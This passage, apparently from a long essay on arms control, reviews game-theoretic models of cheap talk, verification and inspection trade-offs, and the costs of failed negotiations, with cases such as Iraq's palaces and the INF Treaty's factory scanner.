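Without talks, the middle column would be 100 percent in every row. Baliga and Sjöström's general theorem shows that talks can bring the chance of an arms race as close to zero as one likes if exploiters are rare enough. One in a hundred isn't very rare by this standard. Most of the arms races left in the first row are between a normal state and a fairly tough one, both of which would have preferred restraint. Talks can't work without these wasteful arms races, because exploiters would also say Hawk if saying it did not usually lead to an arms race.

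Talks may not go this well. The two sides can ignore each other's messages, and then both arm as before. The model also has a second equilibrium with the same three groups in different proportions. In it, nearly half of all states say Hawk, and both sides hold back only about half the time. Baliga and Sjöström offer no reason why states would settle on the good equilibrium.

It is also unclear whether real governments use such a code. Baliga and Sjöström give examples of each strategy. They read Britain's 1912 naval offer to Germany as sincerely dovish, Hitler's 1935 naval treaty as insincerely dovish, and both sides of the 1963 test ban as sincere. Their example of a hawk is Ronald Reagan, who called the Soviet Union an evil empire and later concluded successful arms control talks with it. These cases show that leaders have used all three strategies, but not that rivals understood a hawkish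 message as a sign of willingness to hold back.

### Why believe a promise that anyone would make?

In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), the game theorist Robert Aumann doubted that talk could help in a stag hunt. In his example, each of two players gets 9 if both hunt the stag and 7 if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter gets nothing. A player who intends to hunt hares therefore still wants the other to hunt the stag, because he then gets 8 instead of 7. Both players will promise to hunt the stag whatever they intend to do, so the promise conveys no information. Hunting the stag has the higher expected payoff only for a player who is already more than 87.5 percent sure the other will do the same.

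Likewise, every state in Baliga and Sjöström's model, peaceful or not, wants its rival not to arm. Their answer to Aumann is that states also want to know what the rival will do, and some want this much more than others. Messages carry information because a fairly tough state will accept a lower chance of an unarmed rival in exchange for certainty about what the rival will do, which a very tough state would never do. Aumann's game has no such difference, because the two players' preferences are identical and known, so Baliga and Sjöström's result does not show that he was wrong about that game.

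Experiments test Aumann's claim more directly. In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Russell Cooper, Douglas DeJong, Robert Forsythe and Thomas Ross had pairs of students play a game in which each chose a safe or a risky option. The safe option was worth 800 points whatever the partner did, and the risky one was worth 1,000 points if both chose it and nothing otherwise. Without messages, pairs with some experience of the game almost never earned 1,000 points each. About half of pairs did so when one partner could first announce an intention, and about nine in ten when both could.

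Words alone had a large effect, but the game avoids Aumann's objection because a player who takes the safe option gets 800 regardless and has no reason to mislead anyone. In *Pre-Play Communications and Credibility*, the economist Gary Charness ran a harder test, using Aumann's own payoffs and letting only one player send messages. Players who could not communicate mostly failed to reach the best outcome. When the sender chose a message first and then an action, players coordinated impressively well, so Aumann's conclusion was too pessimistic about how people behave. But when senders chose their action first, behaviour appeared to change, as one would expect if people are more suspicious of a promise from somebody who has already decided what to do. Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton (2001) compared the two kinds of game and found that agreements were fragile when each player strictly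 preferred the other to take the risk.

These results apply to states only in part. The players knew each other's payoffs exactly, and none of them was an exploiter, so the experiments provide little evidence about uncertainty over a rival's aims. A bad guess also cost them only a small amount of money. But without messages they failed to coordinate even though they had nobody to fear, which suggests that silence is more dangerous than theories about rational players imply. The effect of order probably does apply to states. An offer of restraint should be more believable before a government has committed itself to a weapon than after it has secretly begun to build one.

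### Provocateurs and repeated encounters

Baliga and Sjöström later found that talk can also make things worse. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, they add an extremist who lives in one of the two countries, knows how willing its leader is to fight, and can act only by making a public statement. Everyone knows that the extremist wants his own country to be aggressive and the other to back down.

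The other country has reason to listen to the extremist, because he makes a provocative statement only when his own leader is a weak moderate, someone who would normally choose peace but can be frightened out of it. The other country expects this leader to become aggressive, so it responds to the provocation by becoming aggressive itself, and the leader then does the same out of fear. When the extremist stays silent, the other country infers that the leader is not a weak moderate, which makes a hard line from the leader look more likely. Both countries are therefore more aggressive than they would be without him, whether or not he speaks, and every type of leader on both sides is worse off, including the most hawkish.

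A dovish extremist cannot calm a conflict of this kind. His statement would have to make his own leader more peaceful, and in a stag hunt his leader would become more peaceful only if the other country did. Since the extremist always wants the other country to be peaceful, he would make that statement whatever he knew, so nobody would learn anything from it.

In December 2001, militants attacked the Indian parliament. Baliga and Sjöström say Pakistan's intelligence agency had sponsored them. India mobilised, and Pakistan moved troops from the Afghan border to face it. The Mumbai attack of 2008 came when Pakistan's president wanted better relations. A government considering talks will therefore not be the only one sending messages to its rival. Both sides could agree in advance to ignore provocations, but such an agreement is hard to keep because a leader who ignores a provocation may look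 weak.

Other research examines whether states need talks to escape the trap. In Baliga and Sjöström's game, each state chooses once. In Balsgaard's *Arms Races and War* (2016), the two states choose repeatedly, and each can see what the other did last time. Arming now may give a state a temporary lead, but it may also start an arms race that lasts forever, and the fear of such a race gives each state a reason not to arm.

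Far fewer states may arm when they choose repeatedly than when they choose only once. In one version of Balsgaard's model, 20 percent of states are exploiters and 20 percent are pacifists who would not arm even against an armed rival. Half of all states arm if they choose only once, but if they choose repeatedly and value each period at 90 percent of the one before, there is an equilibrium in which only about 6 percent arm at the start. More than two thirds of the exploiters hold back. Balsgaard offers this as an explanation for why far fewer countries acquired nuclear weapons after 1945 than people had predicted.

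If he is right, some of the restraint that follows successful talks would have happened anyway, and the one-shot model overstates the effect of talks. He also finds that doubling the share of pacifists to 40 percent cuts the share of states that arm from a half to a third in the one-shot game. In the repeated game, it raises the share that arm at the start from 6 to 11 percent, because exploiters have less reason to fear retaliation. A state that wants to reassure its rival in talks should therefore say that it will hold back if the rival does, and avoid suggesting that it would hold back regardless. All this depends on each side being able to see when the other has armed, because a state that could arm in secret would have much less fear of starting a race.

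### How rare exploiters have to be

The case from mistrust holds only if exploiters are rare. In the numerical example, Baliga and Sjöström's three-way split of messages becomes impossible once exploiters make up more than about 3.7 percent of states, because too many of the states saying Dove would be lying. The exact figure depends on the invented costs, but it is far below the 70 percent chance of facing an exploiter in the worked example that introduced the expected-value formula. A government that believed its rival was probably an exploiter could not use this argument to justify talks. It would need a reason to think its estimate was wrong, or some other reason to talk.

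For talks to work, the temptation to strike first must also be small. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that their game could describe decisions to start a war as well as decisions to arm, but only if a surprise attack brings little advantage. If the advantage is large, even a state that expects its rival to stay peaceful will want to attack, and the game is probably a prisoner's dilemma, in which they say talking beforehand is no use. The powers of 1914 mostly believed that striking first would bring a large advantage. Talks also can't remove a fear that comes from unreliable warning systems, as in Schelling's model of false alarms, because friendly messages don't make those systems more accurate.

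Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that they assume mistrust is the problem. During the cold war, some people argued that wars happen because nobody has sufficiently deterred an aggressor, and they recommended toughness while others recommended reassurance. The model can't settle that dispute because it assumes that nearly all states would prefer mutual restraint.

Even where talks work, they leave peaceful states exposed. In the example, only 1 percent of states are exploiters, but about 7 percent say Dove and then arm, because conditional cooperators who are almost exploiters also find it worthwhile to deceive. A normal state that has said Dove and heard Dove in reply still faces an 8 percent chance that its rival is about to arm. Baliga and Sjöström show that under any system of cheap talk that ever prevents an arms race, exploiters must sometimes get away with arming against peaceful rivals,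 because stopping them would require them to reveal themselves, which they have no reason to do.

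## The case for verification in place of trust

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, exploiters can arm without meeting a timely response because neither state sees the other's choice until both have chosen. If a state could detect cheating and respond before its rival benefited, even an exploiter might have good reason to keep an agreement, and the state would hardly need to know what kind of rival it faced. On this view, a government considering whether to open talks should put less effort into judging its rival's character and more into finding out what it could monitor.

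In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) accept most of this, but they point out that a state that means to comply could prove it by letting the other side inspect. Fear of secret cheating therefore can't explain why states so rarely limit their arms, unless inspections are themselves dangerous. They argue that inspections can be, because whatever inspectors need to see to confirm compliance may also help the inspectors' government win a war. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

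### How much a state has to see

Their model has two states, a builder that may arm and a watcher that wants to prevent it. In each period the watcher either offers to settle their dispute or takes some costly action, such as an attack, sanctions or a build-up of its own. If they stay at peace, the builder may secretly invest in arms. Investing costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Success becomes public at once, because the builder wants to bargain with its new strength. If the investment fails, the watcher detects the attempt with probability τ. A payoff in the next period is worth δ times the same payoff now.

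Without a deal, the builder arms, and the watcher either puts up with it or pays to respond. A deal would save those costs. Let R be the saving, which the watcher can pass on to the builder as a reward for complying, and can withdraw if it catches the builder cheating. Let G be the gain from arming, meaning how much better off the builder would be with its new weapons than after getting caught. Proposition 2 in the paper is that a deal without inspections is possible if and only if

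δ·[λ + τ(1 − λ)]·R ≥ δ·λ·G − k

The right-hand side is the builder's expected gain from one period of cheating, which is G times the chance of success, discounted, minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is its expected loss. The square brackets contain the chance that the reward ends, which happens if the arming succeeds, or if it fails and the watcher notices.

Suppose δ is 0.95, λ is 0.1, k is 0.05, G is 3 and R is 1. The right-hand side is then 0.285 − 0.05, or 0.235. If the watcher has a 10 percent chance of detecting a failed attempt (τ = 0.1), the left-hand side is 0.95 × 0.19, or about 0.18, so cheating is the better choice and no deal is possible. The left-hand side equals the right-hand side when τ is about 0.164.

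One chance in six of detection is enough to remove the builder's incentive to cheat, even though a builder that kept cheating would get its weapons before being caught about 40 percent of the time. The builder already has a reward of 1 under the deal, so success improves its position by only 2. In each period, the prospect of success adds 0.19 to its expected payoff, while the risk of losing the reward subtracts 0.14 and the attempt itself subtracts 0.05, so the builder breaks exactly even.

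The required chance of detection is sensitive to the other numbers:

| Change | Detection chance needed |
|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 16% |
| Arming costs twice as much (k = 0.1) | 11% |
| The deal saves twice as much (R = 2) | 3% |
| The weapon is more decisive (G = 5) | 39% |
| Arming succeeds twice as often (λ = 0.2) | 43% |

Coe and Vaynman think a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons would change the balance of power much less under the higher limit.

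They also prove that if inspections had no drawbacks, some level of monitoring short of perfection would always support a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. Without a deal the builder will arm anyway, so a watcher that can see everything loses nothing by making one. The proof assumes that each period is short, so little arming can happen before the watcher finds out. The numbers above instead fix the chance of success at 10 percent a period. At that rate, even certain detection would not deter a builder whose G was more than about 10.5, so verification can't do much about a weapon that is both decisive and quick to build.

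The watcher in this model also knows G, which is a large part of knowing the rival's intentions. A real government that didn't know G would have to design its monitoring for the most tempted rival it thought plausible.

### What a few visits can do

Detection chances of this size don't require inspectors everywhere. If an inspector visits two of ten sites at random, a violation at one of them has an 80 percent chance of escaping notice. A state will still comply if it would lose more than four times as much by getting caught as it would gain by escaping. Partial coverage can also make cheating more expensive. A writer for the political science blog Duck of Minerva points out that inspectors usually watch the most likely sites, which are also the cheapest, so a cheater has to build somewhere costlier, which raises k in the table.

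Visits spread over time are harder to plan, because the other side can count them and cheat freely after the last one. Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, analysed this problem as a game in 1962, and the game theorist Michael Maschler developed it in 1966. In the simplest case, the inspector has one visit to use in two months. Suppose an undetected violation is worth 1 to the other side and being caught is worth −5. If the inspector visits in the first month with probability one seventh, and otherwise in the second, violating at once is worth 6/7 − 5/7, or 1/7. Waiting is also worth 1/7, since the other side can safely violate in the second month only if the inspector has already come. If the probability is slightly higher, waiting is the better choice. The other side then waits, and about six times in seven it faces a certain inspection in the second month and complies.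 Maschler saw that an inspector can gain by announcing such odds in advance while keeping the date secret.

### When inspectors see too much

Coe and Vaynman call an agreement with inspections an open deal, and it has to meet two conditions. The first is the earlier inequality, with the higher chance of detection that inspections provide and with payoffs that allow for what the inspectors have learned. The second ensures that neither side would rather walk out. The builder could expel the inspectors and arm openly, and the watcher could use what they had seen to attack. Let E be how much more the watcher would get from a conflict, using the inspectors' knowledge, than from having no deal. The second condition can then be rearranged as

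E ≤ R − λ·G + k/δ

With the same numbers, E can be at most 1 − 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.75. The deal saves 1, but about 0.25 of that has to go to the builder to keep it from expelling the inspectors. Only the rest is available to keep the watcher from attacking.

Suppose spies and satellites give the watcher a 10 percent chance of detection. Any increase has to come from inspections, and each percentage point they add raises E by 0.02, to the builder's disadvantage. A deal is then possible at any chance of detection between about 18 and 47 percent. The minimum is above 16 percent because a watcher with more to gain from attacking has to keep more of the benefits, which leaves less to reward the builder. If each point raises E by 0.15 instead, E reaches its limit when the chance of detection is only 15 percent. The watcher needs at least 16 percent, so no level of openness satisfies both sides, even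 if the builder has no wish to cheat.

The trade-off between transparency and security is worst when the weapons share a site with other secrets. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. Critics called this a loophole. Coe and Vaynman reply that access to those bases might have given the United States targets for a future war, and that a deal with perfect transparency may not have been available.

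Intentions therefore still matter under verification, including those of the inspecting side. A side that honors the agreement has to consider what the other government would do with what its inspectors learn.

### Iraq's palaces

Coe and Vaynman's most detailed case is Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and sent inspectors to check. Iraq repeatedly obstructed them. The American government concluded that Iraq was hiding weapons, but found after the 2003 invasion that it had none.

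Monitoring Iraq from outside would not have been enough. The Washington Institute, a think tank, pointed out that before the Gulf War Iraq had hidden a multibillion-dollar nuclear programme even from international inspectors. Iraq later concealed most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. By 2002 American intelligence agencies expected Iraq to hide things so well that they were not surprised by the lack of direct evidence.

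But thorough inspections threatened Saddam's life. He lived in palaces large enough to conceal weapons work, and the Special Security Office was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and guarding him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In recordings that American forces later captured, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost every visit that Iraq obstructed was to a palace, the security office or somewhere similar. That pattern is good evidence for the trade-off. It fits less well with the popular explanation that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had weapons, because he could have obstructed inspectors anywhere for that purpose.

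Coe and Vaynman's claim that the war would have been avoided without the trade-off is much less clear. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb 2023) divides historians of the war into those who think the Bush administration mainly wanted security from Iraqi weapons and terrorism and those who think it wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If the second group is right, proof of disarmament might have changed little. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer 2020) explains Iraq's behaviour differently. Neither further revelations nor further denials were likely to get sanctions lifted, and the leadership struggled to control its own officials. According to the Belfer Center's notice for a seminar Braut-Hegghammer gave under the same title, officials kept acting as if they had something to hide even after Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995. Saddam's fear for his safety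 cannot easily explain their behaviour.

Daryl Kimball, introducing the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Iraq*, credited the inspectors with removing most of Iraq's prohibited capabilities, even without its full cooperation. They were less successful at reassuring the United States.

### The superpowers and on-site inspection

American and Soviet officials saw the trade-off early. In a 1951 report that Coe and Vaynman found in the archives, the CIA warned that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide things but would also expose more American secrets. In the test-ban talks, Soviet negotiators called compulsory inspections espionage. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space, but not underground, because the two sides couldn't agree on how to verify a ban there. Yet the Soviet Union had accepted inspections in Antarctica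 in 1959, which suggests that it objected to what inspectors might see rather than to inspections in general.

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of long-range missiles and demanded extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately didn't want Soviet inspectors in their factories either. Eight years later, in the SALT I agreement, both sides accepted similar limits without inspections. By then satellites could count missile silos, so the negotiators limited launchers instead of the missiles inside them. This fits the theory well, but it isn't a clean test, because the Soviet Union was behind in 1964 and a freeze would have kept it behind.

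Mobile missiles were harder to count from above. In the early 1980s, American negotiators seeking a ban on intermediate-range missiles asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere". Their colleagues eventually realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right to enter American plants, including ones that made stealth aircraft and radar. The two sides found a narrower solution. The same Soviet factory made the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow, and the two missiles had identical first stages. American technicians developed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that could measure the second stage inside a closed canister, so inspectors could tell which missile was leaving without seeing how it was built. The two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987.

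The scanner shows that good design can ease the trade-off, but other things had changed too. In 1986 the head of the Soviet general staff complained that inspections would let foreigners "see all that shame", meaning the poor state of Soviet divisions in Europe, but the politicians outvoted him. Coe and Vaynman infer how severe the trade-off was from what officials thought of it at the time, but Mikhail Gorbachev's government may have stopped worrying about inspections because it had already decided that it wanted agreements. The arms races Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but nobody knows how much of that spending the trade-off caused.

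### Weapons that look like something else

Whether a state can verify a limit without exposing too much also depends on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines how easily a technology's military uses can be told apart from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors have to get closer to a weapon if it looks like a civilian product, and getting closer reveals more about other things if the technology is in wide use. Vaynman and Volpe graded 24 technologies on these two measures, some of them in more than one period, for a total of 29 cases.

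| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970 | Warships, combat aircraft, artillery |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear fuel production, chemical weapons | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970 |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right of the table the dead zone, and they expect artificial intelligence to belong there. States have made agreements in every other part of the table, but the only one in the dead zone is the ban on biological weapons, which Vaynman and Volpe consider flawed because it has such serious verification problems. Nuclear technology is the most instructive comparison with AI. The same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, so monitoring has to be intrusive. But nuclear plants mostly stand apart from the rest of a country's industry and armed forces, so governments can let inspectors in without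 revealing much else.

Limits on space weapons became harder to verify after the 1960s. In that decade American intelligence could easily tell a scientific satellite from an orbiting weapon, and the 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons in orbit needed no inspections. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspecting satellites could reveal too much about American forces. Three rounds of talks failed, the last of them between 1987 and 1989. The same two governments were then putting the INF treaty into effect, so mutual hostility alone can't explain the failure.

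Vaynman and Volpe graded the cases themselves, and only five fall in the dead zone. They also give a different reason for the success of SALT I. In 1964 the Soviet Union launched satellites and tested missiles with the same boosters from the same sites. By the early 1970s its missiles were in silos and its space rockets looked quite different from them. Reconnaissance satellites improved in the same years that the missiles became easier to recognise, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed.

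### Paying for better monitoring before talks begin

In the expected-value formula for an attempt, better monitoring raises m, the chance of catching a cheat in time. It may also raise s, the chance that talks with a conditional cooperator succeed, because negotiators often get stuck on verification. In the worked example, trying was worth 0.8. If m rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the expected loss from cheating falls from 4.2 to 1.68 and trying is worth 3.32. If s also rises from 0.2 to 0.3, trying is worth 6.32. A research programme with one chance in three of achieving both would add 1.84, more than the original 0.8.

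These figures leave out any exploiters that would comply under better monitoring. In the example, exploiters sign and cheat in 21 percent of cases. If better monitoring led a third of them to comply, the chance of a working agreement would rise from 6 to 13 percent. Any payments the state made to secure their compliance would reduce its gain.

Research of this kind doesn't require the rival's consent or any restraint, and a government can begin it before deciding whether to negotiate. If the research shows that no tolerable inspection would be enough, the government can avoid a futile negotiation. The Pentagon asked Sandia National Laboratories for ways to monitor factory gates in late 1983, just after the first missile talks had collapsed, and Sandia had built a full-scale test site before the INF treaty was ready to sign. The subject has become more pressing since New START expired in February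 2026. *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (Rakotoarimanga, 2026) describes that treaty as the last binding arrangement that let the United States and Russia see each other's strategic forces.

Some monitoring research could make agreements harder to reach. *The Standstill Conundrum* (Gottemoeller, 2021) warns that new sensors and data analysis may reveal the location of mobile missiles and submarines, which states rely on to survive a first strike. A sensor that can verify how many submarines a state has may also help an attacker sink them. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) suggests judging a technology by what it adds to unilateral monitoring, whether the inspected state can control what it discloses, and how it affects concealment. The factory scanner did well on control over disclosure because it measured so little.

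### Detection without a response

Critics reply that catching a cheat is useless unless somebody responds, an objection Fred Iklé made famous in 1961 with "After Detection—What?". In Coe and Vaynman's model, the watcher always withdraws the reward when it detects cheating. If it did so only half the time, the chance of detection required by their inequality would double, from 16 to 33 percent in the example. If it responded less than about 16 percent of the time, even certain detection would not deter the builder. Failing to respond also lowers the effective value of m. A government that would catch 80 percent of cheats in time but act on only half of those has an effective m of 0.4. With s still at 0.2, the value of trying falls from 3.32 to −0.04.

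The inspectors in Iraq could only report what they found. The Arms Control Association explains that the Security Council decided what to do about sanctions. A response therefore depended on governments with different interests. According to Duck of Minerva, the United States had answered a decade of Iraqi violations with little more than occasional air strikes.

A watcher also has to reward compliance, because detection deters a builder only if the builder has a reward to lose. Iraq had already destroyed its weapons, but if Braut-Hegghammer is right, its leaders had little reason to expect a reward for proving it, since sanctions were likely to stay whatever they disclosed. That amounts to setting R at zero, which makes the left-hand side of the inequality zero however good the monitoring is.

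## The case against: what failed attempts cost

Sceptics accuse advocates of leaving out costs, of which unpunished cheating is only the best known. Some arise only when a state signs a bad agreement. Others come from trying, so a state bears them even if the talks produce no agreement. In the expected-value formula, the costs of signing a bad agreement depend on d (an exploiter's readiness to sign), m (the chance of catching the exploiter in time) and L (the damage if nobody does). The costs of trying belong in C.

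### Impossible or unimportant

The strategist Colin Gray made the most sweeping objection in *House of Cards* (1992). From the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s and the nuclear talks that began in 1969, he concluded that arms control had only ever reflected the state of international relations and never changed it. His explanation, which he called the Arms Control Paradox, was that the more two states want to fight each other, the less they want to limit the weapons they would use, while states on good terms could agree easily but have no need to.

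In the formula, V and the chance of success move in opposite directions. Between bitter enemies, an agreement might be worth 100 and have a 1 percent chance. Between friends, it might be worth 2 and have a 50 percent chance. In both cases the possibility of success adds 1, so a cost of trying of 1 cancels it. But between moderate rivals, an agreement might be worth 50 and have a 20 percent chance, which adds 10. So the paradox rules out worthwhile attempts only if the chance of success falls sharply as soon as there is anything serious to agree about.

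The INF Treaty looks like a counterexample to Gray's paradox, since the superpowers still had thousands of warheads aimed at each other when they signed it. Gray could answer that their quarrel was already ending. His sardonic motto for such cases was "If peace breaks out, can arms control be far behind?" But if every successful agreement counts as proof that relations had already improved, no agreement could ever count against the paradox. Sibylle Bauer makes the more practical reply that arms control also includes information exchanges and other confidence-building measures, which can be useful to states that are nowhere near limiting their weapons.

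The National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Virginia, applies Gray's argument to the present. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that Russia and China are arming to displace the United States and won't sign away the means of doing it. He quotes Ronald Reagan's remark that the superpowers were armed because they mistrusted each other, not the other way round. But if mistrust were the cause, Baliga and Sjöström's model would give a reason to talk. Trachtenberg's case depends instead on the claim that these governments are exploiters, which would arm however safe they felt.

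Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, collects a century of American beliefs that she considers false, including that talks improve relations by themselves and that American restraint leads others to hold back. Adversaries, she writes, pursue their programmes "with minimal regard for U.S. (in)actions". This supports her case less than it seems to, because if rivals pay so little attention, American restraint cannot have encouraged the Soviet and Chinese build-ups that followed it, and a failed negotiation cannot provoke anybody. The only harm from restraint would then be whatever the United States itself went without.

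### Costs that need a signature

Iklé (1960) had already objected in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that detection does not deter cheating without a response. Roberts (2001) explains in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* that Iklé's 1961 article distinguished two military responses. A restorative response returns the military balance to what it would have been without the agreement. A punitive response threatens to leave the cheat worse off than if it had never signed.

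Merely restoring the balance after a violation hardly deters cheating. Suppose an exploiter gains 40 if it gets away with cheating and returns to its starting point if it doesn't. Cheating then has a positive expected value unless detection is certain. Iklé put the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". If the chance of detection is one half, the punishment has to leave the exploiter more than 40 below its starting point to make the expected value negative. Losing any benefits of the agreement can be part of that punishment. Iklé thought the side that punishes must be ready both to spend more on defence and to risk a sharper military competition, and he was pessimistic about whether governments would be.

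Dodge's explanation for their reluctance is that leaders who have celebrated an agreement don't want to tell voters it has made them less safe, so they play down violations and treat people who mention them as alarmists. Senator Malcolm Wallop, who had advised the American SALT negotiators, complained that when governments do argue about violations, they get stuck on legal trivia, which distracts from the state of American forces.

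Roberts thinks some of Iklé's pessimism is out of date. By 2001 the United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, many with their own commissions for handling complaints, and the UN Security Council had become a court of last resort. An American negotiator credited sanctions with helping to change North Korea's mind in the 1990s, but North Korea's 2006 nuclear test weakens that example. Roberts also notes that states rarely punish cheating that doesn't threaten them. For example, Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian governments took little interest in Iraq's.

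The institute also objects that restraint is one-sided. According to Dodge, the United States keeps to the letter of its agreements and often to their "spirit", while its adversaries ignore whatever becomes inconvenient. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* said much the same about the Soviet Union in 1978. Dodge's main example is the treaty banning all nuclear tests. The Senate rejected it, but the United States has kept to its terms ever since, and she says the country has lost much of its skill at designing and producing warheads as a result.

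Lost tests or weapons count against an agreement only if the state would otherwise have wanted them. The United States has refrained from nuclear testing without a ratified test ban, so successive governments must have thought that testing wasn't worth its drawbacks. Where one-sided restraint is a real danger, it results mostly from signing badly, and a government can reduce it by deciding beforehand how it would respond to a violation. Dodge similarly wants Congress to demand a list of the most likely violations, with a concrete consequence for each, before it accepts an agreement.

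Relaxed vigilance is harder to classify, because it could begin as soon as talks do. A public that hears the danger is passing may stop supporting military spending, which would leave the state weaker if the agreement later fails. But talks can also help sustain that spending, because a government that hopes to trade away some of its forces has a reason not to cut them first. In the early 1970s several NATO governments wanted to cut their forces. According to *Words of War*, a book mainly about negotiation during wars, the United States proposed talks with the Warsaw Pact on mutual reductions to prevent those cuts. Neither superpower wanted the talks to succeed. They went on for years, and the NATO governments largely kept up their spending.

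### Costs of talking

Trachtenberg's most direct objection to negotiation itself is that it stops weapons programmes. He argues that American governments usually delay or cancel the weapons they are negotiating about, so when talks are very likely to fail, the country gives up weapons it urgently needs and gets nothing in return. The loss can be large because the delay starts before any agreement, which will probably never come. A government can largely avoid this loss by continuing to build while it talks, though a frightened rival may then doubt that it wants an agreement.

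An insincere partner may want the delay that talks bring. In *How Nations Negotiate* (1964), Iklé used the term "side-effects" for anything that talks bring about apart from an agreement. *Words of War* builds a theory on this idea and calls talks insincere when a party enters them mainly for the side effects. Most of these effects depend on buying time. In August 1920, Polish and Soviet diplomats met in Minsk while their armies fought for Warsaw. Each side wanted to see who would win the battle, so it made demands it expected the other to reject, and the talks collapsed within a week. The two sides had negotiated sincerely the year before, and they signed a peace protocol two months after the Minsk talks.

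Stalling helps an insincere partner only if it uses the time better than the other side does. If both sides keep building exactly as they would have without talks, the insincere partner gains very little. So critics who object that an attempt at agreement both delays the state's own weapons and gives the rival time are mostly counting the same harm twice.

Talks can also lead a state to build more weapons. A government may start programmes it would otherwise skip so that it has weapons to trade away as bargaining chips. If the talks fail, it has paid for weapons it didn't want, and the rival may have built something in reply. Even if the talks succeed, the weapon may by then have its own factories, and workers and officers who want to keep it. But a rival won't concede much to get a weapon cancelled if nobody was going to build it. A government also can't both cancel a weapon and build it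 for the sake of the same talks, so any one weapon can be delayed or used as a chip, but not both.

An offer can weaken a state's position in later talks even when the rival turns it down. Suppose a state offers to give up ten missile bases and the rival demands twenty. If talks resume two years later, the rival will probably treat ten as the starting point, although it gave nothing in return for them. Negotiators call this pocketing a concession. States usually guard against it by offering packages that lapse if the rival refuses any part, but the rival still knows what the state was once willing to give up.

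Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, thinks the fear of seeming eager helps explain why rivals refuse to talk at all. A side that seems eager for limits on weapons invites the other to demand concessions in an unrelated dispute. A Russian official who wants to revive nuclear arms control, for example, has to overcome colleagues who would rather save it as a bargaining chip for talks on Ukraine. Even a hotline can be used this way, because the more Americans stress how important it is for China to answer, the more resolve China can show by not answering.

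Evidence from wars suggests that governments strongly fear looking weak. *Words of War* finds that the two sides held no negotiations on about 83 percent of the days of interstate wars. In December 1877, three days after losing the fortress of Plevna to Russia, the Ottoman government told the European powers in a circular that the time had come for both sides to accept peace "without affecting their dignity". Five days later it sent another to explain that it was not asking as a defeated state. By the end of January, Russian troops had reached Constantinople.

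The first circular probably did the Ottomans little harm, because the Russians had just captured 43,000 of their soldiers and already knew they were winning. In peacetime a request for talks may reveal more, because no battles have shown which side is weaker, but the rival also has fewer ways to take immediate advantage. A government can also hide its eagerness by having a third country propose the talks or by meeting in secret, as Polish and Soviet envoys planned to do in 1919 under cover of a Red Cross prisoner exchange. Weisiger agrees that outside pressure can help, since neither side then has to take the lead, but he thinks its effect is limited.

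Negotiation also takes up senior officials' time, which is scarce. Roberts noticed that when talks with Moscow became less important in the 1990s, the rest of the arms control agenda lost most of its attention, because senior officials had been interested only in the contest with Moscow. How much is lost to a negotiation depends on what officials would otherwise have done with the time. If they would have repaired a neglected early-warning system, the loss could be serious.

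Finally, talks can fail in public. *Words of War* argues that failure often changes the reversion outcome, its term for what a negotiator falls back on if there is no deal. The rival may be bolder, or voters may punish a leader who offered concessions and got nothing. Simple bargaining models and the expected-value formula omit this change, because they treat failed talks as putting both sides back where they started. Trachtenberg adds that more dialogue may only expose more disagreement.

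But failure doesn't always prevent a later agreement. The Soviet Union refused a freeze on missiles in 1964 and accepted similar limits in 1972. The first talks on intermediate-range missiles collapsed in 1983, and the treaty came four years later. These examples are a biased sample, since nobody can list the attempts that governments never made because an earlier failure had embarrassed them.

### How the prospect of talks can make war more likely

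Most of these costs come from governments acting unwisely, such as by overselling an agreement or stopping a programme too soon. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2017) describes a cost that arises even if everybody is rational. In its model, war is the punishment for arming, so anything that makes war less likely reduces the punishment and leads more states to arm.

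In their model, two states have a dispute over something worth 1. Each secretly decides whether to arm, then demands a share. If the demands add up to 1 or less, the states settle and split anything left over; otherwise, they fight. Suppose that war destroys a fifth of what they are fighting over, that an armed state beats an unarmed one 80 percent of the time, and that arming costs 0.09. An armed state can then expect 0.64 from fighting an unarmed rival (80 percent of the remaining 0.8) and 0.4 from fighting an armed one.

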